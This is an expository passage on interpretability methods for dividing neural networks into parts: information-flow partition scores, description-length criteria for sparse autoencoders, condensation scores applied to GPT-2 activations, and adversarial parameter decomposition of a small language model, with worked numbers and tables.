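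It looks like an improvement here, but the example has four units, binary values and only even splits. The proposal left open several problems that arise in larger networks.

### Which values to impose

When B's values are drawn with their normal frequencies, the information flow from B to C measures how much B typically influences C. Janzing and colleagues contrast this with channel capacity, the largest flow that any choice of frequencies could produce. Suppose B detects smoke in one image in a thousand and C copies its signal. With normal frequencies the flow is about 0.01 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit. Someone relying on the first figure could treat B and C as separate modules and would then misunderstand the network in exactly the images with smoke. Capacity has the opposite weakness, because it can depend on values that almost never occur and for which there is little data. Janzing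 and colleagues prefer normal frequencies partly for that reason.

Even if every imposed value is normal for B, it may not fit the rest of the network's state. Setting the duck module to "three ducks" while the image shows an empty car park creates a combination that training never produced. Ay and Polani give an example in which such combinations decide the result. X and Y are copies of the same fair bit, and there are two possible rules for Z:

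- Z always copies X.
- Z copies X if X and Y match, and otherwise flips a coin.

X and Y always match in normal operation, so the two rules produce identical data. But with Y held fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit under the copying rule and 0.31 bits under the coin rule. This difference comes entirely from states where X and Y don't match.

In a deterministic network, each input fixes the value of B, so imposing only values that fit the current input would change nothing. Any useful intervention therefore has to depart somewhat from normal operation. A simple check would be to repeat the measurement with values taken from a different set of inputs, or even from random noise. If the results hardly changed, the choice of values would matter less.

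### Modules of unequal size

A module with few units can't send or receive much information, so minimizing the exchange favours splitting off small pieces. In the network with b = −4, separating x₁ from the other three units gives an exchange of 0.5 bits, the same as the natural partition.

The 2022 proposal calls for a weighting to correct this but doesn't specify one, and reasonable choices give different results. Polani and colleagues judge the coupling between subsystems relative to a subsystem's entropy. If we divide the exchange by the entropy of the less informative module, the two partitions still tie at 0.5. If we divide by the number of units in the smaller module, the natural partition scores 0.25 and ranks ahead of the other. But then adding a useless duplicate of a unit to the smaller module can improve the score.

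In the extreme case, a dead unit never activates and so exchanges no information with other units. Splitting it off gives a minimum of zero and an infinite score, whatever the rest of the network does. Neither weighting fixes this, because a constant unit also has zero entropy. One would first have to remove such units, which means deciding how close to dead a unit must be.

### The trivial single module

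The 2022 proposal requires two modules, because a single module would have no exchange at all, but the choice of two is arbitrary. If a network consists of three separate computations, the best two-way split puts two of them in the same module. One can then apply the method again inside each module, which also satisfies the requirement for hierarchy, but the proposal gives no rule for when to stop.

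Description length can be used without fixing the number of modules, as in the town with eight districts, because, unlike a score that counts only exchange, it also counts the bits used inside each module.

### Exchange in both directions

Modules usually extend over several layers, and signals can pass back and forth between two modules. Suppose module B has one unit in layer 1 and another in layer 3, and module C has one unit in layer 2. C's unit copies B's first unit, and B's second unit copies C's. If we set all of module B at once, we overwrite its second unit and can't see what C sends back. To measure that, we need another experiment that sets C and records B.

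The two experiments give 1 bit in each direction, for a total of 2, although C only returned the bit that B had sent. If the bit crossed the border ten times on its way through the network, adding the crossings would give 10 bits. This total measures traffic, which is relevant to whether one can study the modules separately, but it doesn't measure how much new information each module gives the other.

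Observational data alone can fail to show whether modules exchange information. Transfer entropy is a standard measure for systems that change over time. It is the number of bits that one variable's past adds to the prediction of another variable's next value, beyond what the second variable's own past provides. Ay and Polani consider two bits that start with different values and copy each other at every step, so each alternates between 0 and 1. Each bit's own past predicts its next value perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero, although the information flow is 1 bit. If each bit inverted itself instead of copying the other, the data would be the same, but the information flow would be zero.

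*How else can we define Information Flow* compares several other definitions of information flow for neural circuits and finds that, under each one, information sometimes seems to take an unintuitive path.

### Neurons or subspaces

Every partition so far has assigned whole units to modules. Suppose that two separate computations each pass one value to the next layer, b from the first and c from the second, and that each value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer stores them in two neurons as

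y₁ = b + c and y₂ = b − c.

The next layer has one unit that recovers b as (y₁ + y₂)/2 and another that recovers c as (y₁ − y₂)/2. If we put y₁ in a module with the unit for b, and y₂ in a module with the unit for c, y₁ and y₂ each send 1.5 bits to the other module, for a total of 3 bits. For example, we can compute any value we impose on y₁ from y₂ and the recovered value of c, and that imposed value has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The exchange is zero if we instead intervene along the direction that carries b, because c doesn't change.

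The interventions on single neurons also produce impossible states. When y₂ is 2, y₁ is normally 0. Setting y₁ to 2 makes the recovered value of b equal to 2, which never occurs in normal operation.

Subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space, therefore seem better units than neurons. The 2022 proposal raised this possibility. But the search would then have to choose among infinitely many ways to divide each layer's activation space, whereas a layer's neurons can be partitioned in only finitely many ways. The linear maps that separated syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL don't solve this problem, because the researchers had chosen that distinction in advance.

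### The number of partitions

A network with n units has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 partitions into two modules, which is 7 for the four-unit example and about 9 × 10¹⁸ for 64 units. Each partition requires its own interventions.

Sampling partitions at random gives a good estimate of the average exchange but is much less useful for finding the minimum, because the sample will almost certainly miss the few partitions near it. A search that misses the true minimum overestimates the denominator and makes the network look less modular than it is. Nearly all random partitions are also roughly balanced. With 64 units, about 95% of them have between 24 and 40 units on each side, so small modules have little effect on a sampled average.

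The proposal suggests searching with a genetic algorithm, or using a substitute that takes less compute for most steps and checking the result with the full measure. A substitute based on weights is easy to compute, but existing measures disagree with each other, so there is little reason to expect it to identify the right partitions.

We can't save time by measuring each unit's influence on every other unit once and adding the results for any given border, because information doesn't add up in this way. Suppose three units in module B all hold the same fair bit, and a unit in module C outputs the majority of the three. If we cut any one connection, the other two units still agree and C's output doesn't change, so each connection has zero strength by Janzing and colleagues' measure. If we cut all three, C's output becomes independent of the bit, so their joint strength is 1 bit. Adding the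 separate strengths would give zero, even though all of C's information about the bit crosses this border.

### How many samples it takes

Even for a single partition, researchers have to estimate the exchange from a limited number of runs. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on how much mutual information anyone can certify in this way. Consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information, and suppose that the bound is correct with a probability of at least 99% for every possible distribution. Then, for N of at least 50, the bound is at most

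2 ln N + 5

with a probability of at least 96%, whatever the true value. The result is in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits.

| Samples | Most that the method can normally certify |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 47 bits |
| About 10²⁹ | 200 bits |

The proof relies on the fact that we can't tell from samples how many values they have missed. If 1,000 samples are all different, the source might have infinitely many values, or only a hundred million equally likely ones. We can't rule out the second case, because the chance of a repetition would be only about 0.5%. But that source has an entropy of just 26.6 bits, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. So a method that has to be right about every source can't guarantee more than 26.6 bits of mutual information from these samples.

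A border between modules in a large network might carry hundreds of bits, so this limit matters. But it applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution, and assumptions about the activations can give tighter results if they are true. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's loss from the first's. In their synthetic tests this worked better than existing lower bounds, but it has no guarantee of accuracy. Each loss is at least as large as the entropy it estimates, so the difference can be too high or too low. If the true entropies are 10 and 4 bits, the mutual information is 6 bits, but losses of 11 and 7 would give an estimate of 4, and losses of 13 and 5 would give 8.

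Treating the training set as the whole population of interest makes its frequencies exact, so nothing needs estimating. This avoids the theorem but not the practical problem. With a million inputs and detailed activations, B and C will each take a different value almost every time. If we run the network once for each imposed value of B, every value of B is paired with its own value of C. The calculated flow is then log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, even if the two modules aren't connected.

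To get the correct answer, zero, for unconnected modules, we would have to combine every imposed value with every input, which takes 10¹² runs. Even then, a tiny real influence could change C's exact value every time and bring the result back to 20 bits. This is a finite version of the problem that makes mutual information infinite in continuous networks. Sorting each activation into ten bins, as planned in the 2022 proposal, helps for single units. But a module of ten units then has 10¹⁰ possible states, so few would appear more than once in a million runs.

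### Tests so far

The 2022 proposal reported only that the measure seems to give the right answers in a simple thought experiment with coin tosses. It offered no proof, and the first planned tests were on very small networks. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of the proposal's partition score on a trained network.

Béna and Goodman's networks would be a good first test of the measure, because each half needs to send the other only one bit. The measured flow should be close to 1 bit in each direction in the networks whose halves specialized, and higher in those with more connections and little specialization. If it isn't higher in the second group, either the measure is missing some of the exchange, or the halves can fail to specialize while exchanging very little.

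## Finding the parts of a trained network by description length

Instead of proposing and scoring partitions one by one, researchers can train a second model to divide the network's activations or weights into parts. They can use description length to guide the division or to evaluate the result.

### Sparse autoencoders as codes

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns each activation vector into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has a fixed direction for each feature and approximates the original vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its value. Training minimizes the error of this approximation plus a penalty on active features. The dictionary has D features, and L0 is the average number active per vector.

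This objective gives no reason to stop enlarging the dictionary. With more features to choose from, an autoencoder can usually reach the same error with fewer of them active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore treat the autoencoder as a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the decoder once and then the feature values for each activation vector. Among autoencoders whose error is below a chosen tolerance, they prefer the one with the shortest description. For each active feature, the code has to state which feature it is and what value it has, so

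bits per vector ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D),

where B is the number of bits needed for a value. The table compares a published autoencoder for the eighth layer of GPT-2 with two extremes, taking B as 7.

| Description of one activation vector | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Autoencoder with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

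The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 × 1,999, but its formula adds the 7 bits rather than multiplying by them. After this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the autoencoder also has an unfair advantage because it captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

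These figures leave out the decoder, which matters most at the sparse extreme. A dictionary that listed every activation vector in a billion-token dataset would need only about 30 bits to pick one out, far fewer than the autoencoder, but the dictionary itself would be as long as the data. The autoencoder's decoder contains 25,000 × 768 numbers. If each takes 7 bits, the decoder takes 134 million bits, and the total saving over raw activations exceeds this after about 34,000 tokens.

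Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, then compared those with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active features contained spots and fragments of digits, and most of the bits were used to state the features' values. Large dictionaries with few active features contained near-copies of whole digits, and more bits were needed to state which features were active. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. The result is appealing, but it covers one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye.

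A short code is not necessarily readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a second requirement, independent additivity, which says that the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. A decoder that only adds directions meets this requirement for the activations, but the rest of the network may still combine the features in other ways. If a later unit computes the exclusive-or of two features, adding up what each feature does alone cannot explain that unit's output.

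### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature often turns into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a case with dozens of features for the letter "P", each for a different context. Splitting is useful if the narrower features capture a real distinction, but otherwise it adds features without explaining anything more.

Their toy model has two yes-or-no properties, A and B. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each and activate both when the properties occur together. It can also learn three features that never activate together: A alone, B alone, and both. The three-feature version always has the lower L0, because it activates only one feature when A and B occur together, but it doesn't always have the shorter code. In the table, A and B each occur in 10% of inputs.

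| How often A and B occur together | Features | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% (independent) | A alone, B alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% | A alone, B alone, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

If the properties are independent, splitting wastes 0.016 bits per input. Once they occur together in more than about 2.5% of inputs, splitting gives the shorter code.

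The two sets of features hold the same information, so the set with the lower total correlation has the shorter code. As with the correlated apples and bananas, this criterion can favour less natural parts, in this case a feature for "both A and B" over the separate features for A and B that a person would prefer.

Features can also form a hierarchy. Suppose that 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. Separate features for birds and for other animals take 0.938 bits per input. Coding first whether there is an animal and then, if so, whether it is a bird takes 0.922 bits. An L0 penalty favours the separate features, since at most one is active at a time, whereas the hierarchy activates two for each bird. The hierarchical code saves bits as the conditioned score does, by coding a latent using the one above it.

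The main practical limitation is that the criterion only selects among autoencoders that are already trained. Researchers have to train a set of them, find out how much precision their values need, and compare their total description lengths. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested adding the entropy to the training objective but didn't try it.

Later work has confirmed that splitting is also common in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders of two sizes on the same small language model. Of the features in the 4,000-feature version, 57% had more than one close match in the 32,000-feature version.

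Researchers have also questioned whether a learned dictionary is needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the neurons in feed-forward layers form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. If so, the neurons may give a shorter description, because there are fewer of them, which makes each index shorter, and no decoder has to be sent. This would remove one argument for replacing neurons with learned features, though it would not make the neurons easier to understand.

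### The condensation score on GPT-2

An autoencoder's features come without scopes, so they don't show which tokens a feature concerns. Kirchner, whose three-token experiments had used latents designed by hand, went on to score latents taken from language models. The procedure was as follows:

1. Run 50,000 short windows of text through a language model and record the activations at the last token, when the model has read the whole window.
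2. Extract a few hundred features with a sparse autoencoder. For comparison, do the same with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and with random directions.
3. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no latent with a threshold, so that it is on for a chosen percentage of windows.
4. Give each latent a scope, consisting of the token positions with which it shares information, and keep the most informative latents.
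5. Compute the conditioned score and compare it with the score for storing each token separately.

Every token is also stored in full, so the text can always be rebuilt. A latent therefore improves the score only if it saves more bits on the tokens in its scope than are needed to read it. Kirchner varied the threshold and reported each method's best score.

The first test used artificial data whose true latents were known. Seven binary latents influenced eight observed variables: one affected all eight, two affected half of them each, and four each affected a neighbouring pair. Each latent was on 15% of the time. Kirchner mixed the seven into six dimensions and added noise so that no method could read them off directly. The sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the true latents' score, and its best threshold was 15%, the true rate. Principal components and random directions did much worse.

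The second test used the first eight words of simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset, with a four-layer transformer and GPT-2 small. The sparse autoencoder again scored best, followed by principal components and then random directions, though the differences were smaller. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it gives information about almost the whole window. The top principal component mostly showed whether the last word was a function word, such as "a" or "to".

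#### Why principal components won the induction task

In the third test, the text consisted of five random words followed by the first word again. A model that continues the pattern should produce the second word next, and GPT-2 small did so 75% of the time. Kirchner recorded the activations at the repeated word. The shared latent is the identity of the repeated word, which appears at positions 1 and 6. The words came from a list of 50, so this latent has log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits.

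Principal components did clearly better on this test. Kirchner kept four latents per method. Each of the autoencoder's four responded to a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", so all four were off for 92% of texts. Together they give about 0.56 bits about the word. Each principal component was on for roughly a fifth of the words, and none corresponds to a recognizable concept, but four such latents can give up to 2.9 bits if they are independent. With a list of eight words, four single-word latents would give 2 of the 3 bits, which fits Kirchner's finding that the gap between the methods shrank for shorter lists.

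Kirchner argues that condensation calls for one latent with 50 values, which the autoencoder has split into 50 features with the same scope. This is a reply to the objection that the autoencoder would have done better with 50 latents. On this view, families of split features should show up as groups with identical scopes, and merging them should improve the score. Whether merging helps depends on how the features are counted. Coded separately, the 50 features take about 7.1 bits. Eisenstat's theory allows only one latent per scope, so the 50 features would count as one latent with a joint entropy of 5.6 bits, and splitting would add no bits.

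The induction result does answer the concern that the procedure is circular. Kirchner found that the autoencoder's features scored worse than the principal components, even though they had at least as much mutual information. The procedure therefore doesn't simply favour the features with the most mutual information, as one might expect given that it uses mutual information to assign scopes and rewards latents that share information with many tokens.

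#### Ordinary text and the missing test

On random twelve-token windows from the open web, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the tokens separately. Kirchner's explanation is that nothing in such text is tied to fixed positions. The fourth token of a random window, for example, has no particular role. Neighbouring words certainly share information, but a few yes-or-no features attached to numbered positions captured almost none of it. The null result therefore doesn't rule out shared latents in the text. Grammatical units might work better than positions as the observed variables.

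The methods ranked in the same order in every variation Kirchner tried, but the size of the differences depended on how the score weighted different questions. This weighting is one of about a dozen choices in the procedure.

More importantly, Kirchner proposed a test of the agreement theorem but did not run it. The test is to train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether their best latents agree in the theorem's sense. As of October 2026, no published follow-up appears to have done this.

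### Dividing the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights carry it out. Parameter decomposition looks for parts among the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* states three requirements for the parts, which it calls components:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original network's weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
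- Simplicity: each component involves few weight matrices and has a low rank.

A rank-one matrix measures how far its input points in one direction and writes a proportional amount in another. A component's rank is the number of these read-and-write pairs it contains. Each requirement excludes a trivial answer. Without simplicity, the whole network could be a single component, and without minimality, each weight could be its own component. Without faithfulness, the components could belong to a different network that gives the same outputs.

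Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, was the first of these methods. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains, the earlier method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then trains the sum of the k most important components to reproduce the original output. Each component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs too much memory for large models. The stochastic version instead divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, and trains a separate network to predict which ones an input needs. It tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the subcomponents predicted to be unnecessary.

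In toy models with known mechanisms, these methods have recovered those mechanisms even when they did not line up with neurons, attention heads or layers. They also worked when a mechanism had several dimensions and when the network stored more features than it had neurons. Another study found the attention heads that perform induction in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task.

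#### The adversarial version

Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a complete language model. Their method gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token, then multiplies the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be partly or completely removed. Training minimizes the change in the network's predictions under such removals, plus a penalty on the importance values. Some removals are random, and others are adversarial, chosen by an optimizer that searches for the combination that changes the predictions most.

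Testing many combinations of components rules out a decomposition that is only a lookup table. Suppose someone invents one component for each training text. Each component reproduces the network's output on its own text and does nothing useful on others. If only the right component is left on, the output is perfect, although the components show nothing about how the network works. If some of the others stay on too, they spoil the output, and the decomposition fails the test.

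The penalty on importance leaves another loophole. One subcomponent can serve two unrelated tasks, and dividing it in two wouldn't reduce the number in use at any token. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use. For a subcomponent that a batch of text needs s times, it is

s × log₂(1 + s).

A subcomponent needed 1,000 times adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two needed 500 times each add about 8,970 in total. The form of the penalty comes from description length. An error in a subcomponent does more harm the more often the network uses it, so a frequently used one must be described more precisely, which takes more bits. The researchers say they chose the formula largely by experiment.

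The researchers applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across its 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to and from activations. On average, 205 of these subcomponents were needed to process a token. Many had roles that were easy to describe, such as responding to the word "it" or to coordinating conjunctions. In the attention layer they examined most closely, subcomponents usually spanned several heads, which supports earlier evidence that heads are poor units for analysis.

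The decomposition leaves out a good deal of what the network does. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversarial test also exposes a weakness, and the table shows how far the predictions moved from the original model's when the optimizer had more steps to search for harmful removals.

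| Steps of adversarial search | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

So there are sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because inactive parts of a network add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, and an adversary can make the noise add up by removing just the parts whose noise is negative. But they expect much more robustness to be achievable, though they can't yet say how much is enough.

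#### Comparison with transcoders

When each method used its usual training objective, the adversarial method preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders at the same sparsity. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they received those activations as input, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received input that earlier transcoders had altered. With all subcomponents of non-zero importance kept, the weight decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition.

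The weight decomposition also seems to avoid feature splitting. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available was increased eightfold, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. Bushnaq and colleagues add that only 2.7% of the subcomponents from the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest. This figure is weaker evidence, because few subcomponents from different runs match closely, and a subcomponent with no match is counted as one that didn't split.

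#### Grouping the pieces

A mechanism may need several subcomponents from different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group them by minimizing

Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often the network needs group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. The first term counts the bits needed to state which groups are in use. The second stands for the cost of describing what they contain, and α sets its weight.

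Suppose there are 1,024 groups, and two rank-one subcomponents are each needed 100 times. Kept separate, they take 200 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α bits. If the network always needs them at the same tokens, merging them leaves 100 uses of a rank-two group, which take about 1,000 + 200α bits and so save about 1,000. If it never needs them together, the merged group takes 2,000 + 400α bits, because every use includes a part that isn't needed. This is the trade-off in condensation between storing shared information once and making people read things they didn't ask for.

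The grouping considers only subcomponents needed at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms that work across tokens. In induction, for example, one part may act on an earlier word and another on a later one. The researchers did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

They also question whether their method should look for a short description of the weights in use, since interpretability needs a short description of the computation. The two can differ because simple weights can interact in complicated ways through the network's nonlinear functions. Nobody has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

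#### Larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that the weights alone don't determine a unique decomposition, so they use activations to narrow the choice. Their method learns features and rank-one weight components together. Each feature switches one component on or off. Training minimizes the errors in reconstructing the activations and the output of the weight matrix, with a limit on how many features are active.

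They applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. A language model had to find the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same component of a matrix from Gemma-2-2B. It succeeded 62% of the time. For components from the adversarial method, it succeeded 20% of the time, which is chance.

This doesn't show that the newer method is better at the same task, because Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the weights and that unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. They had found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Without them, the method is closer to a transcoder, which they describe as a special case of it. The adversarial method's score at chance may also mean that it failed to train properly on the larger model, since it is sensitive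 to its settings and its components were about as interpretable as transcoder features in its developers' own test. The largest complete language model decomposed in these studies is still the one with 67 million parameters.

### Assumptions about the shape of a concept

Each method can only find parts of the kind that its objective rewards.

| Method | What it divides | Kind of part it favours |
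|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one token | A direction that is rarely active |
| Principal components | Activations at one token | A direction with high variance, often active |
| Condensation score, as Kirchner applied it | Tokens at fixed positions | A yes-or-no latent that many positions share |
| Parameter decomposition | Weight matrices | A low-rank piece that few tokens need |

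The induction task violated the sparse autoencoder's assumption that concepts are rare yes-or-no flags. A sparse autoencoder also ignores the order of tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) show in *Priors in time* that standard autoencoders implicitly treat concepts as independent from one moment to the next, whereas activations in language models have rich structure over time. If a text keeps the same topic for 100 tokens, a code that describes each token's activations separately includes the bits for the topic 100 times. A description that is short by the autoencoder's formula can therefore still contain a lot of duplicated information.

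### Do different runs find the same parts?

If a network has one correct set of parts, a good method should find it from any random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method five times and matched each part to its closest counterpart in the other runs. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and averaged the similarities.

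| Parts compared | Average similarity to closest counterpart |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoder features, trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Weight decomposition: directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| Weight decomposition: directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Weight decomposition: whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
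| Whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is 0.25. The figures are well above those before training, so the runs have something in common, but the typical subcomponent from one run still has no near-copy in another.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the parts are right either. The transcoders with a similarity of 0.81 had the same kind of training as those in which 57% of features had several matches in a larger dictionary. Runs with the same dictionary size can thus agree closely on features that would change if the dictionary were larger. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these similarities. A network may have many equally good decompositions, so two faithful ones could look different.

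The agreement theorem for condensation allows for this kind of difference because it covers latents only when they are grouped with those above them. Comparing single directions can therefore miss the agreement that the theorem guarantees. To test the theorem on a trained network, one would assign scopes to the parts from two runs, group the parts by scope, and measure how many bits of uncertainty remain about one run's groups when the other's are known.
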